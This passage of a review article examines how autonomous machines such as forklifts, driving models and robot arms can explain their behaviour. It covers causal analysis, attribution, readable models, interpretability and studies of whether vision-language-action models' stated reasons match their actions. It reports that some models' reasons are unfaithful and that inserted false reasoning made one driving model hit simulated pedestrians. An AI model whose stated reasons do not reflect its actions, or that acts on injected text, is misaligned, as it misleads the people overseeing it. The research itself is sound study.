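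A case like the two matches could easily occur in a warehouse. Suppose the lamp is dim and the lens is dirty, and either is enough to keep the score below the threshold. A technician who cleans the lens and repeats the test will find the truck still does not brake, and may wrongly conclude that the lens was not a cause. The definition identifies the lamp and the lens together as the cause. Elimelech and colleagues also use a measure called the degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of factors in the smallest cause that includes a given factor. The lamp and the lens would each have a degree of one half.

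Elimelech and colleagues tested their approach on 32 simulated crashes in which a neural network steered a car along a track with 6 to 15 obstacles. They looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track. The median size was two obstacles in the simplest scenes and three in the most crowded ones. Such a set lets an engineer reproduce the crash in a simpler scene, but it does not necessarily show how to prevent it, because the original scene may contain another set that is also sufficient. Elimelech and colleagues say that obstacles whose removal prevents the crash may make better explanations, and leave them to future work.

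### "Why this and not that?"

When people ask why something happened, they often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) uses the standard terms "fact" for what happened and "foil" for the alternative. For example, why leaves turn yellow in November rather than in January is a different question from why they turn yellow rather than blue. A closely related type, the counterfactual explanation, identifies a change that would have produced the foil.

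The software has to guess the foil, which is what the user expected to happen. Herbold and colleagues wrote a program that does this for buildings in which rules control the devices, such as "if the meeting room is occupied, turn the status light orange". The program distinguishes three kinds of confusion: the system did something other than what the user expected, it did nothing, or an error occurred. After an error, the program uses the result of the last rule that fired as the foil. Otherwise, it ranks the possible rules by whether the user created them, how often they fire and how often the program has explained them.

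If a different rule fired, it also measures how similar the two rules' conditions are, by dividing the number of conditions they share by the number of distinct conditions across the two rules. For example, one rule turns on a fan if the room is above 25°C and someone is in it. Another turns on the air conditioning if the room is above 25°C, someone is in it and it is summer. They share two of the three distinct conditions, so their similarity is 2/3.

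In one test, most people have left a meeting, but a few are still in the room. Alice sees the group in the corridor and wonders why the light is orange. The program gives a score of 0.83 to the rule that turns the light green when the room is empty, 0.45 to the rule that switches off the lights in the evening, and 0.36 to a colleague's rule that turns them blue if it is going to rain at lunchtime. The first rule scores highest, so Alice gets the explanation that the light is orange instead of green because the room is occupied. A language model corrects the explanation's grammar and is instructed not to change the meaning.

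There were only four such tests. Herbold and colleagues devised all the scenarios and made up some of the numbers behind the scores. In another test, Alice's light is off because the door is not quite shut. The program replies that there was motion in the room or the door contact was open. This is logically correct, because the light turns green only if there is no motion and the door contact is closed, but Alice still has to find out which condition failed.

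The same sentence pattern would produce something like "The truck did not brake because it detected no person in its path," which the driver could have guessed. In the office, a person wrote down every condition and can check it, such as whether a door is shut, but the truck's condition depends on a neural network's score, which the rules do not explain.

### Two true answers about the forklift

Invented figures show what a counterfactual explanation could add. The truck travels at 3 m/s towards a colleague who is standing still, 4 m ahead. It takes 0.3 s to react to a detection and then slows down by 3 m/s every second. The driver does nothing, and the tracker passes on the first detection at once. The distance needed to stop is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance:

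3 × 0.3 + 3² / (2 × 3) = 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4 m

At 4 m, the detector gives the colleague a score of 0.42. The score rises as the truck approaches, but does not reach the threshold of 0.5 until the colleague is 2 m away. That is 0.4 m less than the truck needs to stop, so it hits the colleague at about 1.5 m/s.

| Threshold | Speed | Detects the person at | Needs to stop | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
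| 0.50 | 3 m/s | 2 m | 2.4 m | Collision |
| 0.40 | 3 m/s | 4 m | 2.4 m | Stops with 1.6 m to spare |
| 0.50 | 2.5 m/s | 2 m | about 1.8 m | Stops with about 0.2 m to spare |

The truck would have stopped if its threshold had been 0.40, or if it had been travelling at 2.5 m/s. The threshold and the speed each meet the three conditions for an actual cause. But if the manufacturer set the threshold and the warehouse set the speed limit, an accident report that cites only one of these causes could be accurate and still mislead readers by suggesting that only one organisation was responsible. Citing both would be fairer, though it would not settle how to share the blame.

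The choice can also be hidden in the model. Elimelech and colleagues treat the shape of the track as fixed and let only the obstacles vary, partly because they think changing the track would mean explaining a different failure. That is reasonable for a race track. But if a manufacturer's software treated the threshold as fixed in the same way, it would keep attributing crashes to fast drivers and dim lamps, and could never identify the threshold as a cause, however many crashes it analysed.

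One way to choose between the two might be to ask which change is smaller. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the work on simulated crashes by measuring the size of changes. The earlier method could only remove obstacles, but the new one can also move them slightly. It defines the responsibility of a variable as 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change involving that variable that would have avoided the failure. In one simulation, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so the earlier method gave all five a responsibility of 1. The new method gave them values from 0.36 to 0.90, with the three highest going to the obstacles that together reproduce the crash.

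The movements of obstacles on a track can all be measured in metres, but thresholds and speeds have no common unit, so the result depends on how the analyst compares them. Suppose an analyst tries only the two changes in the table. In raw numbers, the threshold changes by 0.1 and the speed by 0.5, which gives responsibilities of 0.91 and 0.67, so the threshold comes first. As proportions, the threshold falls by 20% and the speed by 17%, which gives 0.83 and 0.86, so the speed comes first. A finer search would change the numbers again, since any speed below about 2.7 m/s would have been enough. Yaacov and colleagues leave the measure of distance to the user and test two. For obstacles this choice is technical, but here it determines which company is listed first.

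Both changes have drawbacks. At a threshold of 0.40, the truck also brakes for every shadow, coat or roll of plastic film that scores between 0.40 and 0.50. If that happens ten times a shift, any of those extra emergency stops could shift the load or surprise a driver following behind. Drivers may also start to ignore the system or look for ways to switch it off. At the lower speed, a 100-metre run takes 40 seconds instead of 33. A counterfactual about a single near miss doesn't include these drawbacks. To recommend a lower threshold, an engineer would need to know how often the detector gives such scores when nobody is there, and no analysis of this one event can provide that.

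### How far the tests have got

Beyer and colleagues searched for work on self-explaining systems up to April 2025. They found 507 papers and selected 105, of which only 24 met their definition. They rate these on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, people can access an explanation while the system runs. At level 2, the system detects that its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. Level 3 adds versions for different groups, and level 4 adds follow-up questions and adaptation to the individual. A level 5 system could explain all of its behaviour to everyone concerned, including what it would have done in other circumstances. The statement that the truck would have stopped at 2.5 m/s therefore belongs to level 5.

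No working system in the review gets beyond level 2. Its table lists five systems at level 2 and eight at level 1, and the other eleven papers describe concepts. One of the five detects unusual behaviour in a model car and matches it to a list of causes its developers trained it on. Another explains events in a driving simulator, and a third was demonstrated in a smart home. MAB-EX exists only as a partial prototype. Beyer and colleagues place its concept at level 4 in their text but level 3 in their table, which suggests that the scale applies only loosely to unfinished systems.

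The search relied on words such as "self-explanation" and "self-diagnosis", so it probably missed systems that engineers describe in other terms. Even so, the result agrees with Dominik and Drechsler's complaint that published approaches are high-level and give few clear steps for implementation. Beyer and colleagues also found no accepted standard for evaluating self-explanations, and none of the 24 papers tested whether explanations stay stable when the inputs change slightly.

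The tests of causal methods are larger but narrower. Yaacov and colleagues used two driving simulators and 15 types of track, with 100 crashes on each. Their method generally found explanations in fewer simulation runs than the earlier method. They measured the effort of finding an explanation because, they reasoned, the algorithm always returns a valid one. This guarantee holds in a simulator where only the obstacles vary, but a real aisle also has dust, glare and moving people.

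### Outdated models, computing time and other firms' parts

All of these designs depend on a model of the machine, which can become outdated when the machine changes. Suppose that the detector's supplier sends an update that lowers the threshold to 0.45, and nobody updates the explanation model. The truck will then give fluent explanations based on a threshold it no longer uses. Blumreiter and colleagues include a learning component that updates the models, either automatically or by asking experts, but they accept that updates can come late. If a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather, and the model contains no similar event, the explanation has to wait until the event has been added.

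A model of a system's context is harder to keep accurate than a model of its software. Jha points out that engineers often build context models in advance from expert knowledge and must update them as conditions change. For example, if the boxes in a warehouse are restacked every night, a model of their layout is out of date by morning. Leue and colleagues would require explanations to follow from provably correct models of both the system and its context. They consider this achievable for the system, but acknowledge that a model of the context is always a simplification.

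Computing time limits what a machine can explain immediately. To find the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces a crash, an exhaustive search has to simulate every combination of the obstacles the car sensed, and each additional obstacle doubles the number of combinations. In tests by Elimelech and colleagues, the median number of simulation runs rose from 64 with 6 obstacles to 1,152 with 15. Estimating each obstacle's responsibility first, from 200 random trials, reduced the 1,152 runs to 399 and still found the smallest sets. In the simplest scenes, however, it increased the number of runs from 64 to 237. Skipping the final step, which removes unnecessary obstacles, reduced the number to about 207 in the most crowded scenes, but the explanations then contained a median of 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

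The forklift covers the 4 m to the colleague in 1.3 seconds. If each simulation took one second, 399 of them would take nearly seven minutes, so this kind of analysis is better done in an office after the event. A tree prepared in advance can supply a one-sentence explanation in the cab.

Parts from other suppliers are an obstacle to both. Blumreiter and colleagues expect that industrial machines, which stay in service for a long time, will have to work with systems that cannot explain themselves, and suggest adding a separate explainer that observes such a system from outside. They also note that machines need a shared vocabulary to explain their joint behaviour. Beyer and colleagues review a smart-home design in which each device has a small explaining component and a central component combines their reports. This design would suit a forklift with parts from four firms if all four agreed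 to supply an explaining component.

Elimelech and colleagues treat the controller as a black box, noting that a proprietary system may not allow anyone to insert measuring code. But their method has to run the controller hundreds of times in altered scenes, so the analyst needs a working copy and a simulator that produces realistic camera images. A warehouse would normally have neither. It may not even have the 0.42 score. If the supplier designed the detector to report only people who score above the threshold, the truck receives nothing until the colleague is 2 m away, and its log will show an empty aisle until then.

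## How can the learned parts be explained, and are the explanations true?

If the supplier released the detector's scores, the warehouse would learn that the colleague in the aisle scored 0.42, but not why. Training gave the detector a very large number of numerical weights, and none has a label such as "dim light" or "half hidden by a box".

An engineer has four main ways to explain the learned parts. Software can divide the score among features of the image, or the supplier can replace the network with a model that people can follow. Some newer models generate reasons in words before they act. Researchers can study the network's internal activity directly.

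All four can produce an explanation that is convincing but wrong. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output. Researchers can't look that cause up, so they change whatever the explanation names and check whether the output changes.

### Dividing up the score

Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs. They are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model has given its output. The simplest is the gradient map. Software calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter, and colours the image by the result. Colour on the colleague's helmet would suggest that the detector had responded to the person, while colour on the yellow floor markings would suggest that it had learned where people tend to stand.

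However, a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Switching on a lamp changes thousands of pixels by a lot, so the map may not predict the result well.

Shapley values can handle larger changes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the players are features of the input. If N is the set of all n features and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, the share of feature i is:

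φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is the change in the score when i is added to S. The share is therefore the average change that i makes over all orderings.

Some invented scores for the forklift's detector show how this works:

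| | Good light | Poor light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person in clear view | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Person partly hidden | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The hiding lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.55 (−0.35) if it comes first, and from 0.80 to 0.42 (−0.38) if it comes after the poor light, so its average change is −0.365. The poor light changes the score by −0.10 if it comes first and −0.13 if it comes second, an average of −0.115. The two averages add up to the total change of −0.48.

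Either moving the boxes or fixing the lamp would have let the truck detect the colleague at that distance. The braking rule requires a score of at least 0.5, and with the lamp working and the boxes still in place, the score would have been 0.55. But because hiding gets about three quarters of the total, a warehouse manager might move the boxes and leave the lamp broken. If the analyst applied the same formula to the yes-or-no detection instead of the score, hiding and poor light would each get −0.5. Both calculations are correct, but the manager can't tell which one was used from a report that gives only the percentages.

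Two features have only four combinations, but 20 regions of an image have more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of combinations. The analyst also has to decide what counts as an absent feature. The table assumes that somebody photographed the same scene with the lamp on. With one image, the software has to fill the "missing" regions with grey, blur or pieces of other images, and the detector's training data may have contained nothing similar.

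The usual check on an attribution has the same weakness. In a deletion test, the tester covers the pixels that the map ranks highest and runs the detector again. If the map is faithful, the detector's score should fall faster than when the tester covers pixels at random. But the score may fall just because a grey patch is unfamiliar, whatever it covers. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem in a related test by erasing whole objects from driving footage and filling in a plausible background. Five people rated edits made by three programs, and the best program averaged 4.61 out of 5. The team still had to discard some images, such as those in which a tail light's red glow remained after the car was erased.

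Another test leaves the image alone and replaces the model's weights with random numbers. This destroys everything the network learned, so a map that depends on what it learned should change completely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that plain gradients passed this test, but some popular methods produced nearly the same picture as before because they were mostly tracing the edges in the photograph. An engineer could easily have mistaken a neat outline of the colleague for evidence that the detector recognises people. A method can pass this test and still rank the pixels wrongly.

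### Models that people can read

Engineers can build a model that people can follow, instead of explaining a network afterwards. For control, one option is to copy the network's behaviour into a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as "Is the pole leaning left by more than two degrees?" Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They recorded what a trained network did in many situations and fitted a tree to the records. They then let the tree take control, recorded what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, and fitted the tree again. The second step matters because a tree that makes a small mistake soon reaches situations the network would have avoided.

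On the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, their tree performed as well as the network, and they could prove that it kept the system stable. But the tree's inputs were a few meaningful numbers, including the cart's position and the pole's angle, which another model would have to extract from camera images. The tree's branches are the real reasons for what the cart does if the tree controls it, but if the network keeps control and the tree only describes it, the two may disagree, possibly in the rare situation that someone later needs explained.

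Concept-based models are meant to make decisions about images equally readable. A network first estimates a set of concepts that people have names for, and a simpler model then decides from those estimates alone. For the forklift, the concepts might be "helmet visible", "legs visible" and "upright shape". An engineer could see that the boxes had lowered the estimate for "legs visible", then correct that estimate by hand to check whether the decision changed.

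A farm-monitoring study, *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), measured how much accuracy a model loses when its decisions must be explainable. It tested models that grade sheep's pain on three levels from photographs of their faces. One version had to base its decision on eight numbers describing parts of the face. Its agreement with the correct grades was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 for an encoder that offered no explanation.

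The study also shows that average accuracy can make a concept look better learned than it is. The model's estimates of the concepts were right 80% of the time overall, but accuracy differed widely between common and rare signs of pain. The same could happen in a warehouse. If a person's legs are visible in 95% of the training images, a model that always outputs "legs visible" is 95% accurate on that concept, but it is wrong whenever boxes hide the legs.

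A concept's name may also be wrong. *Clarity* (2026) describes models that gain accuracy from concepts that help predict the answer but do not mean what their labels suggest. *AnyBottle* (2026), which trains a concept-based model to imitate a black box, warns that the copy may reproduce the original's shortcuts instead of exposing them. If the forklift's detector relied on floor markings, the copy might rely on them too but label them "upright shape".

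### Cars and robots that state their reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text and produces movements. Some of these models first generate a sentence or more of reasoning. This text is more appealing than a heat map because anyone can read it, and because it comes before the action and so could be part of its cause.

One widely tested example is NVIDIA's driving model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). A language model receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and generates a short statement linking something in the scene to a driving decision. A second component uses this statement, along with other inputs, to calculate a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds. NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning in difficult cases than with a version that produces only paths. NVIDIA also used reinforcement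 learning, which rewards good outputs, to make the path agree with the stated reason.

But the second component also has access to the camera information, so it could calculate the path from that and ignore the sentence. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such driving models, notes that a path that follows a piece of reasoning need not result from it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. In 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

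A basic check is whether the stated reason fits the scene and whether the car's path matches the reason. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 outputs of the successor model, Alpamayo 1.5, by hand. They judged 50 of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the reason misdescribed the scene, for example by calling a vehicle in the next lane a "lead vehicle". Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that didn't match, which left 74 of the 150 outputs with both a reliable reason and a matching path.

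The reasons were more reliable for routine driving than for harder judgements. For lane keeping, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 for lane changes. Mismatches between reasons and paths also helped identify unsafe paths. When the reason was reliable, 27% of paths that contradicted it were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that agreed with it. Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving. One person also did most of the labelling.

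### Changing the reasons to see whether the action changes

Words and movements may agree because both follow from the same images, so agreement does not show that the words affected the movements. Researchers who study language models have long tested for this kind of effect by editing the model's written reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes two such edits, cutting the text short and inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on the missing or altered part.

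Manalu and colleagues applied this approach to four driving models. They kept the images fixed, edited the reasoning that the model had generated, and measured how far the planned path moved. Any change of wording can disturb such a model a little, so for each scene they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they also measured what happened when they blanked out the cameras. The figures are average movements of the path in metres:

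| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision replaced with one from another scene | Decision rewritten to a different one | Cameras blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than replacing it with the wrong text. For ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than rewording it. The Alpamayo models in this table were tested on a different set of scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to the meaning of the text. Alpamayo-R1 responded less consistently, possibly because the version tested lacked the reinforcement learning step.

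Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasons and actions is weak, because even the largest effect was only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison seems harsh, since a car without images might go almost anywhere, whereas a car that faithfully switched from nudging right to nudging left might shift its path by only a metre or so.

They also compared the direction stated in the unedited reasoning with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches. On a left-hand bend, a car that moves right within its lane can still end up to the left of its original heading. Yu and colleagues found that, for similar reasons, programs for spotting contradictions did better when given the path relative to the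 lane instead of raw coordinates. Even so, an investigator should not take a stated "left" or "right" from Alpamayo 1.5 as a description of what the car did.

A second team, at Uber, came to a more favourable view of Alpamayo 1.5 after running it in a driving simulator alongside ORION and Alpamayo-R1 (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *VLADriveBench*). ORION looked better at first, because its stated intention to speed up or slow down matched what the car did in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. But when the team inserted one of ORION's own explanations for braking on an empty road, the planned path shortened by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the text's effect had little to do with its meaning.

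Alpamayo 1.5 responded to what the text meant. A false sentence about a car ahead made it plan to brake, and a sentence about accelerating made it plan to go slightly faster. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the false sentence in its reasoning, it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, since both found that the meaning of the text influences Alpamayo 1.5 and has almost no influence on ORION. Nguyen and colleagues also treat their effects as upper limits, because the simulator's images differ from those in Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the cameras less informative and the text more influential.

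If a model's reasons influence its driving, however, a mistake in them can cause an accident. When the Uber team inserted text saying the road was clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped for a parked car every time, and without the false text it stopped for everything. ORION is safer in this one respect because its explanations have so little influence on its driving.

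In robotics, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated arm and generates reasoning before each short burst of movement. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each combination had 600 trials across ten tasks:

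| Instruction | Reasoning | Intended task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

Correcting the reasoning raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, so the reasoning must have done more than restate what the camera showed. The team had predicted a recovery to within 15 percentage points of normal, but the result fell far short of that, so other inputs clearly matter too. The tasks also favoured a large effect, because all ten took place in the same scene and only language indicated which one to do. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene revealed more about the task, wrong reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises further tests in which the same model responded to the names of objects in the reasoning but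 not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. A supervisor reading the text could therefore rely more on object names such as "stove" than on words such as "left" or "then".

Speeding up a robot may also weaken the link between its stated reasoning and its actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) tested a robot model by forcing it to act after only part of its reasoning and measuring how far the action differed from the one it took after reasoning in full. A large difference suggests that the rest of the reasoning mattered. The differences were generally smaller in a faster variant, which let the robot act while it was still updating its reasoning. For the forklift, which has about a second to act, a designer might have to choose between getting an explanation quickly and getting one that reflects how the action was chosen.

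### Training models to give better reasons

Foutter and colleagues tried to train a driving model to give better reasons. They built a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links between the scene, the description, the justification, the decision and the path, and rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61% of its outputs passed all five, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. But the checks compare the model's explanations with its behavior, so, as the team points out, a model could pass all five and still calculate the path in a way its explanation doesn't describe.

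They also edited fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The new model identified the hazard in its reasoning and reacted because of it in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is about five scenes versus three, so it may be due to chance. The low scores are hard to interpret because none of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, but people would most want an explanation after events like these.

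A model's stated reasons may be useful as warnings even if they don't truly explain what it does. For example, a car could slow down when its stated reason suddenly changes. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, added noise, fog and lighting changes to 1,996 scenes. When Alpamayo-R1's stated reason changed by even one word, its path shifted 5.3 times as far as when the reason stayed the same. This is a correlation, since fog can affect the reason and the path separately. Using changed reasons as warnings would also produce false alarms. Darkening the images changed 39% of the reasons but added only 5 centimetres to the average error.

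### Looking inside the network

Internal studies examine a network's activity while it runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) identified which words each of a robot model's internal units tends to promote. They collected one group of units associated with "fast" and another associated with "slow", and activated each group separately in the model OpenVLA. In simulation, the robot's hand moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. The labels therefore referred to something that affects movement, although the model had never received feedback about what its movements meant.

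Single units are often ambiguous, however. As *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) explains in connection with driving models, a network can learn more features than it has dimensions, so one unit takes part in several unrelated features. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network. It turns the internal activity h into a longer list z, in which only a few entries may differ from zero, and then reconstructs the activity from that list:

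z = TopK(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

The autoencoder learns E, D, b and c by making the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining entry stands for one thing, such as "red light ahead".

In a case similar to the forklift example, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studied a model that judges from images of building sites whether an excavator might strike a worker. The study used an autoencoder with 32 active entries to test whether separate features represent the worker, the excavator and the spatial relation between them. It attributes the model's false alarms to a tendency to treat the presence of both as a hazard, even when the image shows otherwise. A heat map would probably not have revealed this, because it would have highlighted the worker and the excavator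 in either case.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) tested what features of a simple single-camera driving model respond to and how they affect its driving. Editing a traffic light or stop sign in the image changed certain features as expected. Turning individual features up or down smoothly changed the planned steering and braking in the corresponding direction. Together, these tests are better evidence of what a feature means than a plausible label, because they connect the feature to something in the world and to something the car does. For robot arms, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) adds that a feature's meaning depends on where in the model's input it is active. A feature active at the positions for the coming movement may track the closing of the gripper, while one active at the image positions relates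 to the scene.

The most extensive of these studies shows how an obvious explanation can be wrong. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the internal activity of the model π0.5 during one task, then replayed it when the model had a different scene and instruction. The robot followed the movement of the old task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated trials. The effect varied widely between models, and was only 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5.

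They then repeated the experiment on a real arm and moved the original object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm closed its gripper at the old position, whether or not anything was there. So activity that anyone would have labelled "reach for the plush toy" meant something like "go to this point above the table". Without the replay, the arm found the moved object, so the full model can correct its aim. But the result may help explain why such robots often fail when somebody moves things slightly.

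Grant and colleagues also found that strong results about a model's internal activity can mislead. A simple program could read the type of instruction from the models' activity with over 99% accuracy, yet the robots often ignored the instruction, so information can be present in a network without influencing what it does. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 trials. In another test, a version of the autoencoder that averaged over time steps reproduced more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's activity, but when the robot ran on that reconstruction, its success rate fell from 90% to 3%. The missing few per cent contained the information it needed to tell approaching an object from grasping it.

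Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. Finding no effect therefore does not prove that a feature is irrelevant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, notes that no theorem guarantees that the features an autoencoder finds are the complete or only correct set. This is a serious limitation for accident investigators, because two competent analysts could train autoencoders on the same detector and give the court different lists of causes.

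### Rudin's case against black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by not using black-box models where the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019), she argues that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person relying on it does not know which cases those are.

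She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. When the variables in the data already mean something, such as age or number of previous offences, she finds that the difference in accuracy is often small or absent. People can spot and fix errors in a readable model, which may make it better in the end. Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a fair chance that at least one is readable. She therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well.

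The usual reply is that this condition rarely holds in open environments. A camera image consists of millions of brightness values that mean nothing individually, and no engineer can list in advance everything that might appear on a road. The Alpamayo-R1 paper makes a related argument for driving models that learn the whole process from sensor input to driving path, because training can then optimise all of it together, without hand-designed interfaces between the parts. It also acknowledges that such models remain fragile in rare and dangerous situations.

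For tables of meaningful variables, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's view. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two relevant studies, neither of which used camera data. In the first, a comparison across 16 pharmaceutical tasks, opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited margin. The second, in public policy, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

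In perception, readable models show a clearer loss in performance. The readable sheep-pain model lost about 0.09 on a scale where the best model reached 0.61. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for trees that decide the cases they can explain and pass the rest to a black box. In a bird recognition test, a tree of at most eight successive questions about concepts was as accurate as a concept-based model that ended in a small neural network. But the tree gave a sufficient explanation for only 57% of the images, and a network still had to recognise the concepts. A forklift with such a detector could at least record which detections came with a readable explanation.

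In control, whether a readable model loses performance depends on its inputs. The tree that balanced a pole lost no performance because it started from a few meaningful measurements. For driving on open roads with cameras, the closest evidence is about models that give better reasons, not fully readable models. In the German scenes, Foutter and colleagues' more consistent model had an average path error of 4.32 metres, about 4% higher than the 4.17 metres of the model trained on accuracy alone. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that stated reasoning helps robots only when it is reliable and relevant to the action, and that longer or more explicit reasoning is not better in itself.

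None of these studies compares a readable controller with a large learned one on the same open road, so the claim that large models perform better there rests largely on the lack of a readable competitor. The large models' own record is mixed. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which OpenVLA and an earlier version of π0.5 always failed when objects were moved slightly, and π0.5 itself succeeded at most 38% of the time. If a model that nobody can inspect is chosen because it copes with unfamiliar scenes, good results in familiar ones are weak grounds for preferring it.

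Rudin's rule would probably permit the forklift to use a neural network for detecting people, since no readable detector is known to do that job as well. It would not permit one for deciding when to brake, which needs only a few numbers such as distance and speed. If the two steps are kept separate, an engineer can look up the detector's score and compare it with a threshold. A single model that turned camera images directly into brake commands would provide no such score, so the engineer would have to rely on heat maps, stated reasons or internal features, whose accuracy is uncertain.

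## Do explanations help the people who use and supervise these systems?

Even a true and timely explanation from the forklift would be useless unless it led the driver to do something better, such as slowing down before a dim aisle. Researchers have looked for these effects in car passengers, drone operators, ship navigators and nuclear plant crews. Their findings differ, partly because "help" can mean several things.

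### Six outcomes

| Outcome | Usual measure | On the forklift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Ratings on a questionnaire | The driver says the automatic brake is reliable |
| Understanding | Questions about the situation and what will happen next | The driver knows that the brake works poorly in this aisle |
| Workload | Ratings of effort, eye movements | How much effort it takes to follow the display |
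| Speed | Time until a person decides or takes over | How soon the driver's foot reaches the pedal |
| Correct decisions | Share of choices that were right | The driver brakes when necessary and otherwise keeps moving |
| Over-reliance | Share of the system's mistakes that a person accepts | The driver waits for a brake that never comes on |

Psychologists usually study the second outcome as situation awareness, which covers noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next.

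Trust is easy to measure, but a higher score is not necessarily an improvement. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that higher trust in the automation was associated with less attention to monitoring it. That may do little harm if the automation is excellent. But if a truck fails to detect people in poor light, its driver should trust it less in a dim aisle than in a bright one, and an explanation that raised trust everywhere would make the dim aisle more dangerous.

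Stated trust is also a poor guide to what people do. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which people who trusted an automated aid more were not reliably more likely to depend on it. In the paper's own two experiments, trust also correlated only weakly with following advice. In a report by the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, USAARL, aviators' stated trust was not enough to predict their use of automation, but a heavier workload did make them more likely to comply with it.

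### When a car gives the wrong reason

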